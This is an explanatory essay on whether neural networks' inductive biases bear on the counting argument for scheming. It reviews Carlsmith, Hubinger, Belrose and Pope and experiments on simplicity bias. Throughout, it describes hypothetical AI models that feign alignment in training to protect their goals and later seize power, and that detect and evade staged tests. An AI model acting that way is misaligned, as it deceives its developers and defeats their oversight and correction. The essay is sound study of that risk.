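# Can the inductive biases of neural networks settle the counting argument for scheming?

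## What is the counting argument for scheming, and why does inductive bias bear on it?

Scheming, also called "deceptive alignment", is a hypothetical outcome of AI training in which a model behaves well because doing so serves a goal it will pursue later. The counting argument is one of the main reasons for expecting it. The argument is that many goals would give a model a reason to pretend, while few would lead it to behave well without pretence, so training that selects for good behaviour seems more likely to produce a pretender. Whether this follows depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning how it chooses among models that behave equally well.

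### How training selects a model

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights. They then run the network on a sample of data, measure the error, work out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and make those changes. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and a big training run may repeat it more than a million times. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written about AI risk, describes deep learning as a search for a computer program that does a task well, and adds that we usually know very little about how the resulting program works inside.

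For language models, this search happens in stages. In pretraining they learn to predict text. In later stages they answer questions or carry out tasks, a human or an automatic grader gives the result a score, called the reward, and SGD adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An "episode" here means the period over which training pushes the model to get results. A model loses no reward by ignoring what happens after the episode.

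Reward depends on what a model does, and two models can do the same thing for different reasons. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) with an analogy of Cotra's. A child inherits a large business and must hire someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want the child's approval, and schemers, who want control of the business for their own purposes and will act like saints until they have it. Hubinger argues that a developer is in the child's position, because a schemer tries to look as much like a saint as it can throughout training.

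*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest treatment of the subject. It lists three requirements for a schemer. The model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must care about something beyond the end of the episode. And it must conclude that earning reward now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. The usual reason given for that conclusion is that SGD would alter a low-scoring model, perhaps including its goals, so a model that wants to keep its goals has reason to score well. Carlsmith is not confident in this reasoning, because training might keep changing a model's goals even if it scores perfectly, in which case scoring well would not protect them.

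### Four kinds of model that earn high reward

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could end up scoring well.

A "training saint" wants gold coins on the episode, which is what the developers reward. A "misgeneralised non-training-gamer" wants something that coincided with coins in training. If the only round gold objects it met were coins, it might want round gold objects, and its scores would be the same as if it wanted coins. Neither model aims at the training process itself, whereas a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" understands how the scoring works and wants a high score for its own sake. A schemer also understands the scoring and aims at a high score, but only as a means to what it ultimately wants, which might be paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time.

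Any of the four could be dangerous, and a real model might mix several motives. Carlsmith singles out the schemer because it has the strongest reason to hide its motives and may work against its developers' safety efforts while they still control it.

### The strict argument and the hazy one

With the four classes in place, the strict counting argument runs as follows.

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward: the coins, something that tracks the coins very closely, or the reward itself.
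2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that scheming really is a good way to promote such goals.
3. There are therefore "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

"More" is in quotation marks because the space of possible goals has no agreed definition and looks infinite, so the goals can't literally be counted. Carlsmith uses "count" loosely for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to regions of such a space.

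The strict counting argument is that schemers outnumber other models even among those that get high reward in training. This improves on a cruder argument, that most possible goals are bad and so a trained model will probably have a bad one. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still produce cars because they don't arrange parts at random. Training doesn't select goals at random either, and the strict argument partly accounts for this by considering only models that get high reward.

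Carlsmith still doesn't rely on it, because of the step from 3 to 4. The natural way to make that step valid is to assume that SGD is equally likely to land on any individual high-reward model. But schemers differ from non-schemers as a class, and that difference may affect which models SGD finds. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess Chinese, but the ratio hardly matters if Bob prefers Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better to spread probability evenly over cuisines than over restaurants.

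In a toy calculation, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a figure Carlsmith made up for illustration. A goal drawn at random would almost never be a non-schemer's. But if each step of gradient descent cuts the remaining goals by at least half, 100 extra steps cancel the whole disadvantage, and that is very few in a run of a million. So even an enormous ratio need not be an obstacle if something in training makes a non-schemer worth the extra steps, though the calculation doesn't show whether anything does.

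Carlsmith relies instead on the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy for long-term goals. So the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a strong reason why training will not select a schemer. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming a more robust possibility than, for example, a model seeking reward so that the laboratory's staff get pay rises. Nobody worries about that case, though it is possible in principle, because only one rather odd goal leads to it.

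Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like someone to break it into parts that can be examined separately. Another worry is that the possibility of scheming may feel weighty to Carlsmith mainly because the people around him take it seriously. Even so, some version of the argument accounts for a good part of the probability he gives to SGD selecting a schemer. The argument is best read as a reason to give scheming some weight when we lack better information about how SGD selects models. Such information could raise or lower that weight.

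### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a training process pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Hubinger illustrates this with another example from Cotra. A network is trained to sort pictures into two classes, with blue pictures of one shape in the first and red pictures of a different shape in the second. It could get a perfect score by sorting on either colour or shape. If it is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped, the two rules give opposite answers, and Hubinger says networks always turn out to have learned colour. Nothing in the training data favoured that rule, so the learning process itself must make colour easier to learn.

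Hubinger argues that saints and schemers both do what the developers want throughout training, so we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour in training and have to use inductive bias to predict which one we will get. The argument assumes training so varied and demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Harder test cases will not separate saints from schemers, because a schemer with the same understanding passes them too.

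The comparison with colours and shapes is imperfect because a schemer has an incentive to distort the test. A network that classifies by colour or shape has no such incentive, so an experimenter can swap the colours and see what it does. The equivalent test for a schemer is a staged opportunity to misbehave, seemingly unobserved. Hubinger expects such tests to catch some early schemers but to stop working as models get better at telling staged opportunities from real ones. If he is right, inductive bias matters more for scheming than for most questions about how networks generalise, which researchers can usually test directly.

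We can describe an inductive bias as a prior, which gives each possible solution a probability before we consider the training data. We can then picture training as discarding the solutions that fit the data badly and sampling from the rest in proportion to their prior probability. In this picture, the strict counting argument assumes a uniform prior over individual models. The dispute is over which prior to use instead, and two candidates come up often.

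A simplicity prior gives more probability to solutions with shorter descriptions. In Hubinger's version, the description is the code needed to write down the algorithm that the network's weights carry out.

A speed prior also penalises solutions for the number of computing steps they take, so a very short program that a simplicity prior favours does badly if it runs for a very long time.

Simplicity could also affect which model SGD selects without an inductive bias toward simplicity. Carlsmith points out that a model with a simpler goal might store it in fewer weights and use the spare ones to earn more reward. SGD would then favour the model only because of its higher reward, whereas an inductive bias would favour one model over another even if both earned the same reward. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that these are two ways of describing the same thing, but Carlsmith was not convinced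 that the distinction can be dropped.

Hubinger says that researchers understand the inductive biases of neural networks poorly, and that simplicity and speed are the two they know how to analyse, though there may be others. Hubinger's best guess is still that gradient descent produces a deceptive model by default, whether or not the path training takes affects which solution it finds. Hubinger leaves open how strong this bias is, but measures it in bits, each of which doubles the odds against a non-deceptive model. Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one, which a modest change to training might overcome, whereas ten thousand bits could require a fundamentally different way of training.

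### The reply that only the biases count

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the number of possible schemers is irrelevant. They argue that one can infer that schemers are more likely from their greater number only by giving every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any, and they reject that rule. Their main support is a parallel argument that would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks never generalise beyond their training data. They think the hazy version fails for the same reason, since it applies the same rule to an even less well-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer. In their view, judgements about how likely scheming is should rest on the inductive biases that networks actually have, and they believe current evidence about those biases points against scheming.

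That last claim is separate from the rest, since one could accept that counting proves nothing and still think that the biases favour schemers. An argument from simplicity would lead roughly to that view. Someone who believes the hazy argument can also agree with Belrose and Pope about what would count as good evidence. Carlsmith writes that counting can go wrong by neglecting training pressure, and that it would be very good news if this pressure worked against schemers overall. The two sides disagree about how much to worry in the meantime, and about what the evidence on biases already shows.

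*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that counting should make us unsure what goals an AI will have, but denies that counting can justify confidence in a bad outcome, because the proportions depend on which features of a mind we count and on the selection process. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The reply is fair, but neither it nor the objection helps us find out what SGD selects.

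### Published estimates

Several people have put numbers on the likelihood of scheming, and the conditions attached to them vary a good deal.

In November 2023, Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% that a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power for itself or for other AIs. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than human level, coherently goal-directed and situationally aware, and that developers have trained by standard methods: pretraining, then reinforcement learning from human feedback on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. Carlsmith calls the number a gut estimate with no quantitative model behind it, and expects the risk to be higher for more powerful models and lower with training on shorter tasks.

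In an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, Wheaton put the probability of deceptive alignment arising by default in transformative AI below 1%. Wheaton assumes pretraining followed by human feedback on diverse tasks, and excludes models that manipulate people to get reward directly, treating them as a separate danger.

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope gave the lowest estimate, "perhaps 0.1% or less", for the spontaneous emergence of scheming in future AI systems. In January 2025, Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* returned to the earlier figure of about 25%, but for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete.

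Carlsmith's estimate is at least 250 times Belrose and Pope's, but the two are estimates of different probabilities. Carlsmith assumes a model that has coherent goals and knows it is in training. Belrose and Pope do not assume this, and they doubt that training will produce models with a distinct inner goal. Someone could accept Carlsmith's 25% and still give a much lower figure for AI systems in general if they think few systems will meet his conditions.

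## Does the success of deep learning refute the counting argument?

Belrose and Pope make a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training data but badly on new data of the same kind. Large networks mostly don't overfit, although a count of the possible networks implies that they should.

### The parallel argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* presents a counting argument that neural networks should overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on unseen data, while one that overfits can do almost anything on that data. So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

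Before deep learning, many researchers expected any model with more adjustable numbers than data points to predict new data badly. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a popular textbook from 2006, illustrates the worry with curve fitting. Infinitely many polynomial curves pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them make terrible predictions about any other point.

Belrose and Pope apply the argument to a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of those sums to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training data contained only 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 of the functions get all of them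 right. That number also has about 430 million digits.

A function picked at random from these would solve roughly one in 20,000 unseen problems. The share of functions that would solve more than half of them is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. The network that Caballero and colleagues trained did generalise to new problems.

The argument also implies that larger networks should overfit more, since they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks never do worse if developers scale the starting weights and training step size to suit the width.

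Goldstein and colleagues showed that real networks can compute the bad functions, which answers the objection that those functions are irrelevant because no real network could compute them. They trained classifiers on the usual data, but added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training data right but scored below 53% on separate test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD found a network that scored 98.5% on the test data. The poisoned networks usually had weights similar to those of the networks SGD finds, so ordinary training led to good solutions even though bad ones were nearby.

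These results show that SGD does not sample at random from the functions that fit its training data. They are weaker evidence about schemers, because a schemer, unlike a poisoned network, would pass an ordinary test.

### Equal probability over what?

Belrose and Pope trace both errors to the principle of indifference, the rule that gives every possibility equal probability. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to land evenly. A falling die could in principle come to rest at any angle, and if we gave every angle the same probability, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. We could also divide the possibilities for any event into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and conclude that it has a 50% chance.

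Bertrand's paradox illustrates the difficulty. It concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a randomly drawn chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. There are at least three reasonable ways to work out how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

1. Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
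2. Pick a radius, then pick a random point on it and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is closer to the centre than that. The probability is 1/2.
3. Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

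Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the methods disagree. For AI systems, we could likewise spread probability evenly over goals, behaviours or weight settings, and get different answers about how likely schemers are.

The 2026 essay defending a middle position on counting arguments relies on this puzzle. It compares counting goals to measuring countries on a flat map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on the common Mercator map, and the share of "goal space" that belongs to dangerous goals may be just as misleading, because a goal is a simplified description of a complicated mind.

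One critic of the essay objected that this would rule out using probabilities in any new situation. The author replied that the essay claimed only that Bayesian reasoning has to get its starting probabilities from somewhere, and that counting is a poor source. Another critic pointed out that the chord puzzle has no answer because nobody has said how to draw the chord, whereas there is a fact about how AI systems come into being, even if we are unsure what it is. This critic also described a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't, and argued that anyone who would accept it must have some probabilities in mind. The author granted that, but was reluctant to bet at anything near even odds.

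In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle of indifference. He gave the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be guilty, as a die is designed to make each face equally likely, but it still seemed sensible to him to start with a probability of around one in a thousand for any particular resident. Belrose answered that a detective should use whatever evidence there is, such as which groups commit more murders. Belrose also argued that dividing the possibilities by person makes sense here because we care about which individual is guilty, and that we have no similar reason to divide goals in any particular way.

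Belrose and Pope have a second argument for readers who want to keep some form of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the most basic variables, the ones that explain the others. If an AI had a distinct goal that explained its behaviour, we might then be entitled to spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the counting argument for schemers would survive while the one for overfitting failed. Belrose and Pope deny that goals are basic. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They add that training a whole network for one task usually works better than building it from reusable parts, so they don't expect SGD to produce a general planner with a separate component for its goal. Belrose later described this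 as an argument in the alternative, unnecessary for anyone who already rejects indifference.

Carlsmith was not persuaded that goals exist only in a thin sense. If someone wants to go to New York and buys a plane ticket with that aim in mind, the aim seems to be part of the explanation for what they do. Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a thin sense, but he assumes in his estimate that they have goals in a fuller sense.

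### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger thinks the overfitting argument fails for a different reason. He argues that Belrose and Pope should count parameterisations instead of functions. A function specifies the network's output for every input. A parameterisation is one setting of the network's weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Training adjusts the weights, so other things equal, it is more likely to find a function that more settings compute.

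Hubinger's example is a set of data points that lie on a straight line. There are many ways to write a program that draws the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it and many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. For instance, a programmer could take the shortest program that draws the line and add comments that the computer ignores. A shorter program leaves more room for such filler, so it can be written in more ways.

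For example, in a toy model, every program is a string of exactly 20 bits and all strings are equally likely. If a program needs only the first 5 bits, the computer ignores the other 15, so 2^15 = 32,768 different strings run that program. We call these strings its completions.

| Kind of program | Bits needed | Number of different programs | Completions of each | Total strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
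| General rule | 5 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Memorisers | 15 | 256 | 32 | 8,192 |
| Honest goal | 12 | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Schemer goals, same length | 12 | 100 | 256 | 25,600 |
| Schemer goals, 8 bits longer | 20 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The first two rows are the overfitting case. Suppose a memoriser needs 7 bits to store the training data and 8 more to specify what it does on other inputs. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to fill in those 8 bits, so if we count functions, memorisers outnumber the one general rule by 256 to 1. But if we count strings, those that encode the rule outnumber those that encode memorisers by 4 to 1. Someone who counts programs would therefore expect networks to generalise.

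For schemers, the result depends on how many bits each goal needs. If the honest goal and 100 schemer goals each need 12 bits, schemers are ahead by 100 to 1. If scheming takes 8 extra bits, the same 100 schemer goals use all 20 bits and have one completion each, while the honest goal still has 8 free bits and therefore 256 completions, so it wins by 256 to 100. Because 2^6.64 is about 100, schemers' hundredfold advantage in number offsets about 6.64 extra bits, and the honest goal wins if scheming takes 7 or more.

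Hubinger's own argument has the same structure. He assumes that honest and deceptive models need the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, so they differ only in their objectives. Let the simplest aligned objective take *a* bits. A schemer's objective takes *l* bits to specify that it is long-term and *b* more to specify which long-term objective it is. Hubinger argues that a schemer can have any long-term objective, so the *l* bits are fixed and the *b* bits are free. Schemers as a group then have 2^(*a* − *l*) times the probability of the aligned model. They are more probable whenever *l* is smaller than *a*, even if every individual schemer's objective is longer than the aligned one. The memorisers in the table also have some fixed bits and some free ones, but as a group they are less probable than the general rule because they have 7 fixed bits and the rule has 5.

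A commenter pointed out that this calculation includes only one objective that earns high reward without scheming. There might be many, such as goals that track the reward very closely, and their probabilities would add up too. Hubinger agreed that the calculation leaves them out but defended it as the simplest model that shows a counting argument can be consistent with good generalisation.

Belrose also objected that if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, short programs get exponentially more probability than long ones. Belrose regards that as a substantial assumption about what is likely, obscured by the word "indifference". Belrose further pointed out that SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the model to programs of a fixed size,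 and that he had used programs only to show where the overfitting argument goes wrong.

Hubinger seems right about the overfitting argument. Its failure shows that we shouldn't count functions, but not whether counting something else would favour schemers. Belrose's second objection, though, limits what we can learn about real training from the programs. A network is not a string with an unused tail, and nobody has measured how many "bits" an honest goal or a schemer's goal would take up in its weights.

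### Assuming a model that is able to scheme

The 8 extra bits in the last row of the table stand for whatever a schemer needs that an honest model doesn't. An obvious candidate is the ability to deceive people and plan far ahead. Most possible networks can't do either, so one could argue that counting is evidence against scheming.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that networks with random weights can't deceive anyone effectively, and adds that the early language model GPT-2 couldn't either. But the dispute is about powerful AI systems, and Byrnes argues that discussing such systems already assumes that training has made them capable of effective deception. The initial improbability of that capability therefore doesn't count against schemers in particular.

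In the toy model, if the honest model also has to include the 8 bits of planning ability, it needs 20 bits and has only one completion. The 100 schemers still have one completion each, so they again outnumber it 100 to 1.

Byrnes's reply only removes the penalty for abilities that both kinds of model need. A schemer might need extra machinery to connect those abilities to its long-term goal, and it also has to use some computation to keep up the pretence. Byrnes agrees that a bias towards fast computation would be evidence against schemers, though possibly negligible evidence. He also agrees that we can learn almost nothing from counting about systems for which scheming isn't a realistic option. He puts the agents trained on the video game CoinRun in that category, and is unsure whether his picture fits current language models.

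Byrnes was replying to Zack Davis's review of Belrose and Pope's post. Davis had given the post a grudging +9 because he thought its comparison with overfitting was important. After reading the reply, he lowered his score to +1 and explained that he had been assuming networks favour fast computations as well as short descriptions.

Davis also asked what counting adds once we weight goals by their simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours probably will too, but this inference relies on every ticket having the same chance. Suppose instead that a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

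Another participant answered that we can still count if we multiply each number by the relevant probability, and that misaligned goals have the higher total under every reasonable choice of probabilities. Davis asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything deep learning already does well. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

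The toy model partly answers Davis. Counting does add something, since a hundredfold advantage is worth 6 or 7 bits. But we can't tell whether this is enough without knowing the lengths, and the claim about "every reasonable way" of assigning probabilities takes them for granted.

### Does good generalisation count against schemers?

Carlsmith sees two ways to argue from the absence of overfitting to a conclusion about schemers. The first is that counting arguments failed once, so we shouldn't trust them again. He replies with another story about Bob, whose choice of restaurant we were trying to guess from the number of each kind in town. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. A guess based on those numbers would have been wrong, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about where Bob had dinner, or that the guess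 would have been unreasonable beforehand. He would also have given overfitting a substantial probability before seeing how deep learning turned out.

The second way is to treat good generalisation as direct evidence of what SGD prefers, as if we had seen Bob go out of his way to find Mexican food in another city. Carlsmith finds this more promising, but it requires us to name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack, and he has not yet heard a convincing candidate. "Behaves the same way on training data and test data" does not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. The usual explanation for good generalisation is that SGD favours simple functions, a preference that could help schemers if their goals are simpler.

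Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion to Belrose and Pope. He says that the absence of overfitting is the whole reason deceptive alignment is likely, because it shows that networks find simple strategies that account for a lot of data. Pretending to be aligned might be such a strategy. If networks usually memorised their data, he would worry much less, though they would also be much less capable. His argument depends on whether pretending is simple for a network, which we can't infer from good test scores.

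Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to creationist arguments about proteins. Creationists calculate the chance that a working protein will appear all at once, and ignore the small steps by which evolution builds one from another. The proteins that detect red and green light in our eyes are about 96% similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily, however many useless proteins there are. Gyges argues that developers also search close to what they already have, which is mostly data from humans and earlier AI systems. Gyges is mainly arguing against the broader claim that an AI will almost certainly have goals that are fatal to humanity.

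The 2026 essay's author made a similar point in reply to a critic who had imagined listing every possible setting of the weights in an enormous language model. The critic said that very few of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced animals with legs without great difficulty.

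Both comparisons show that a selection process can reliably find something rare. Natural selection can favour legs because they affect whether an animal survives. But the schemers in the counting argument earn as much reward as honest models, so reward can't select against them. Gyges's point about human data avoids this problem because it concerns where training starts, and training might stay close to its starting point even if other solutions would score equally well.

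### The measure that both sides accept

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's post and later published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024). He argues that repairing the counting argument requires comparing the volume of weight settings that produce schemers with the volume of those that don't. This is much harder than counting functions, because it requires working out how many weight settings implement each function. For example, networks have internal symmetries, so swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does.

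Until someone makes that comparison, Turner gives the counting argument roughly no weight, and without it he considers scheming much less likely. He is talking about models that have been pretrained and then lightly trained on human feedback. When a commenter asked about long training on tasks that reward outcomes, Turner agreed that it might well produce an agent with broad aims.

Other commenters questioned the low probability of 0.1%. One asked where it came from, since removing a reason to expect scheming doesn't give us a reason to expect its absence. Another agreed that light training probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5%. Matthew Barnett, replying to Belrose and Pope, also thought that both versions of the counting argument were weak and that 0.1% was too confident. He was more worried that developers would accidentally reward scheming. He also objected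 to the phrase "no evidence", which Belrose defended as a fair description of a negligible amount of evidence.

Hubinger accepts that a counting argument over functions doesn't work. He would be happy to make one over the weights of neural networks, but says we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose agrees that the argument should be about weights, and would measure the possibilities using the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. Belrose wouldn't call this a counting argument, since it doesn't assume that all possibilities are equally likely.

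Belrose and Hubinger disagree about how much existing research can help. Belrose thinks the mathematical literature on networks' biases is a far better guide than arguments about programs, and challenged Hubinger to base his case on it. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties of networks to something like deception. Belrose had never seen anyone make this connection for schemers, and Hubinger did not offer an example.

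## Which functions do neural networks favour?

Belrose proposed measuring each possible outcome of training by its probability under the distribution of a network's starting weights. Researchers at Oxford had already measured this for small networks and found that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Later experiments varied the strength of this bias and tested how much SGD adds to it.

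### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from a network's weights to the input-output function those weights compute. If we draw the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of weight settings that compute f, with likelier settings counting for more.

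In their main experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 artificial neurons, and outputs a single 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to 10 billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function came up.

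Some functions came up many times in the 10 billion draws. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1/89, the second most common has half that probability, the third has a third of it, and so on. If the rule holds for all 2^128 functions, the most likely one is about 10^39 times as likely as the least likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because sampling can't detect functions that rare. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions.

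### The simplicity bound

The functions that came up most often were simple. To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its list of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most about one in a million, and one that takes 30 bits has at most about one in a billion.

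Such a bound holds because a probable function can be identified with few bits. At most 100 functions can each have a probability of 1% or more. Someone who knows the map could list all functions in order of probability and identify any of those 100 by its place in the list, which takes at most 7 bits. So a function with a high probability must have a short description, provided the map itself is simple to describe.

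The bound shows that if a map makes some functions much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple, but it doesn't prove that a map has such a bias. It is also only an upper limit on a function's probability. Functions drawn at random usually have probabilities close to this limit, but the probability of a particular simple function may be far below it.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers use a substitute. They write the function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and apply a measure from the Lempel-Ziv family, which also underlies common file compression. This measure counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. A function that always outputs 0 gives 128 zeros and scores very low, while a function chosen by coin flips gives a string with little repetition and scores high.

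Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how readily its output changes when one input flips. All correlated with probability, but some functions were regular by one measure and not by another. The researchers leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

In a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, more complex labellings were again less probable. Complexity here meant the share of photographs that lay close to a boundary between two labels.

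### Weakening the bias

These results fit the idea that networks generalise because they favour simple functions, but some other property of networks could be responsible. Testing this idea requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

Their method relies on the activation function, the rule by which each neuron turns its summed input into an output. The 2018 network used the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution pushes the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime and weakens its preference for simple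 functions. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs.

They then picked a target function, trained the network on its outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the network with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than the one with a standard deviation of 8. The network with the smaller standard deviation usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other usually learned a more complex one. On very complex targets, both networks did badly.

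The network with the wider starting weights was still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which is roughly 2^K at complexity K. In the network with the narrower starting weights, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancelled that growth, so every level of complexity had a similar total probability.

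A slightly weaker bias would greatly upset this balance. If the probability of each function fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a million times as probable as those with a complexity of 20.

For the counting argument, the number of functions of each kind therefore still matters under the measured prior, as it did in the toy model of 20-bit programs. The cancellation occurs only between simpler and more complex functions. Among functions that are equally complex and about equally probable, the more numerous kind is more likely to come up.

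Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend with handwritten digits and small photographs, where networks generalised worse with a wider spread of starting weights or more layers. They could not carry out the full calculation for networks of that size. They also limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all, and think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training procedure introduces.

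### Does SGD choose as random sampling would?

P(f) describes untrained networks. To get from there to trained ones, we can imagine drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data S. The probability of ending up with a function f is then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

if f fits the data, and zero if it doesn't. P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior, and it keeps the preferences of the prior: if one function was a thousand times as probable as another before training and both fit the data, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

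Developers train networks by SGD, though, which might have biases of its own. An overlapping group, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, had compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They did this a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each run once the network labelled every training image correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images and treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns of labels as a different function.

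Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Bayesian estimate. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each case, and the two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian estimate. Agreement was similar for several variants of SGD, for pictures of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews.

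They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map, and that SGD makes smaller differences that depend on settings such as the number of examples per step. The comparison is coarse because it counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. This is good enough for studying test error, but it can't distinguish models that behave alike on those images and differently elsewhere.

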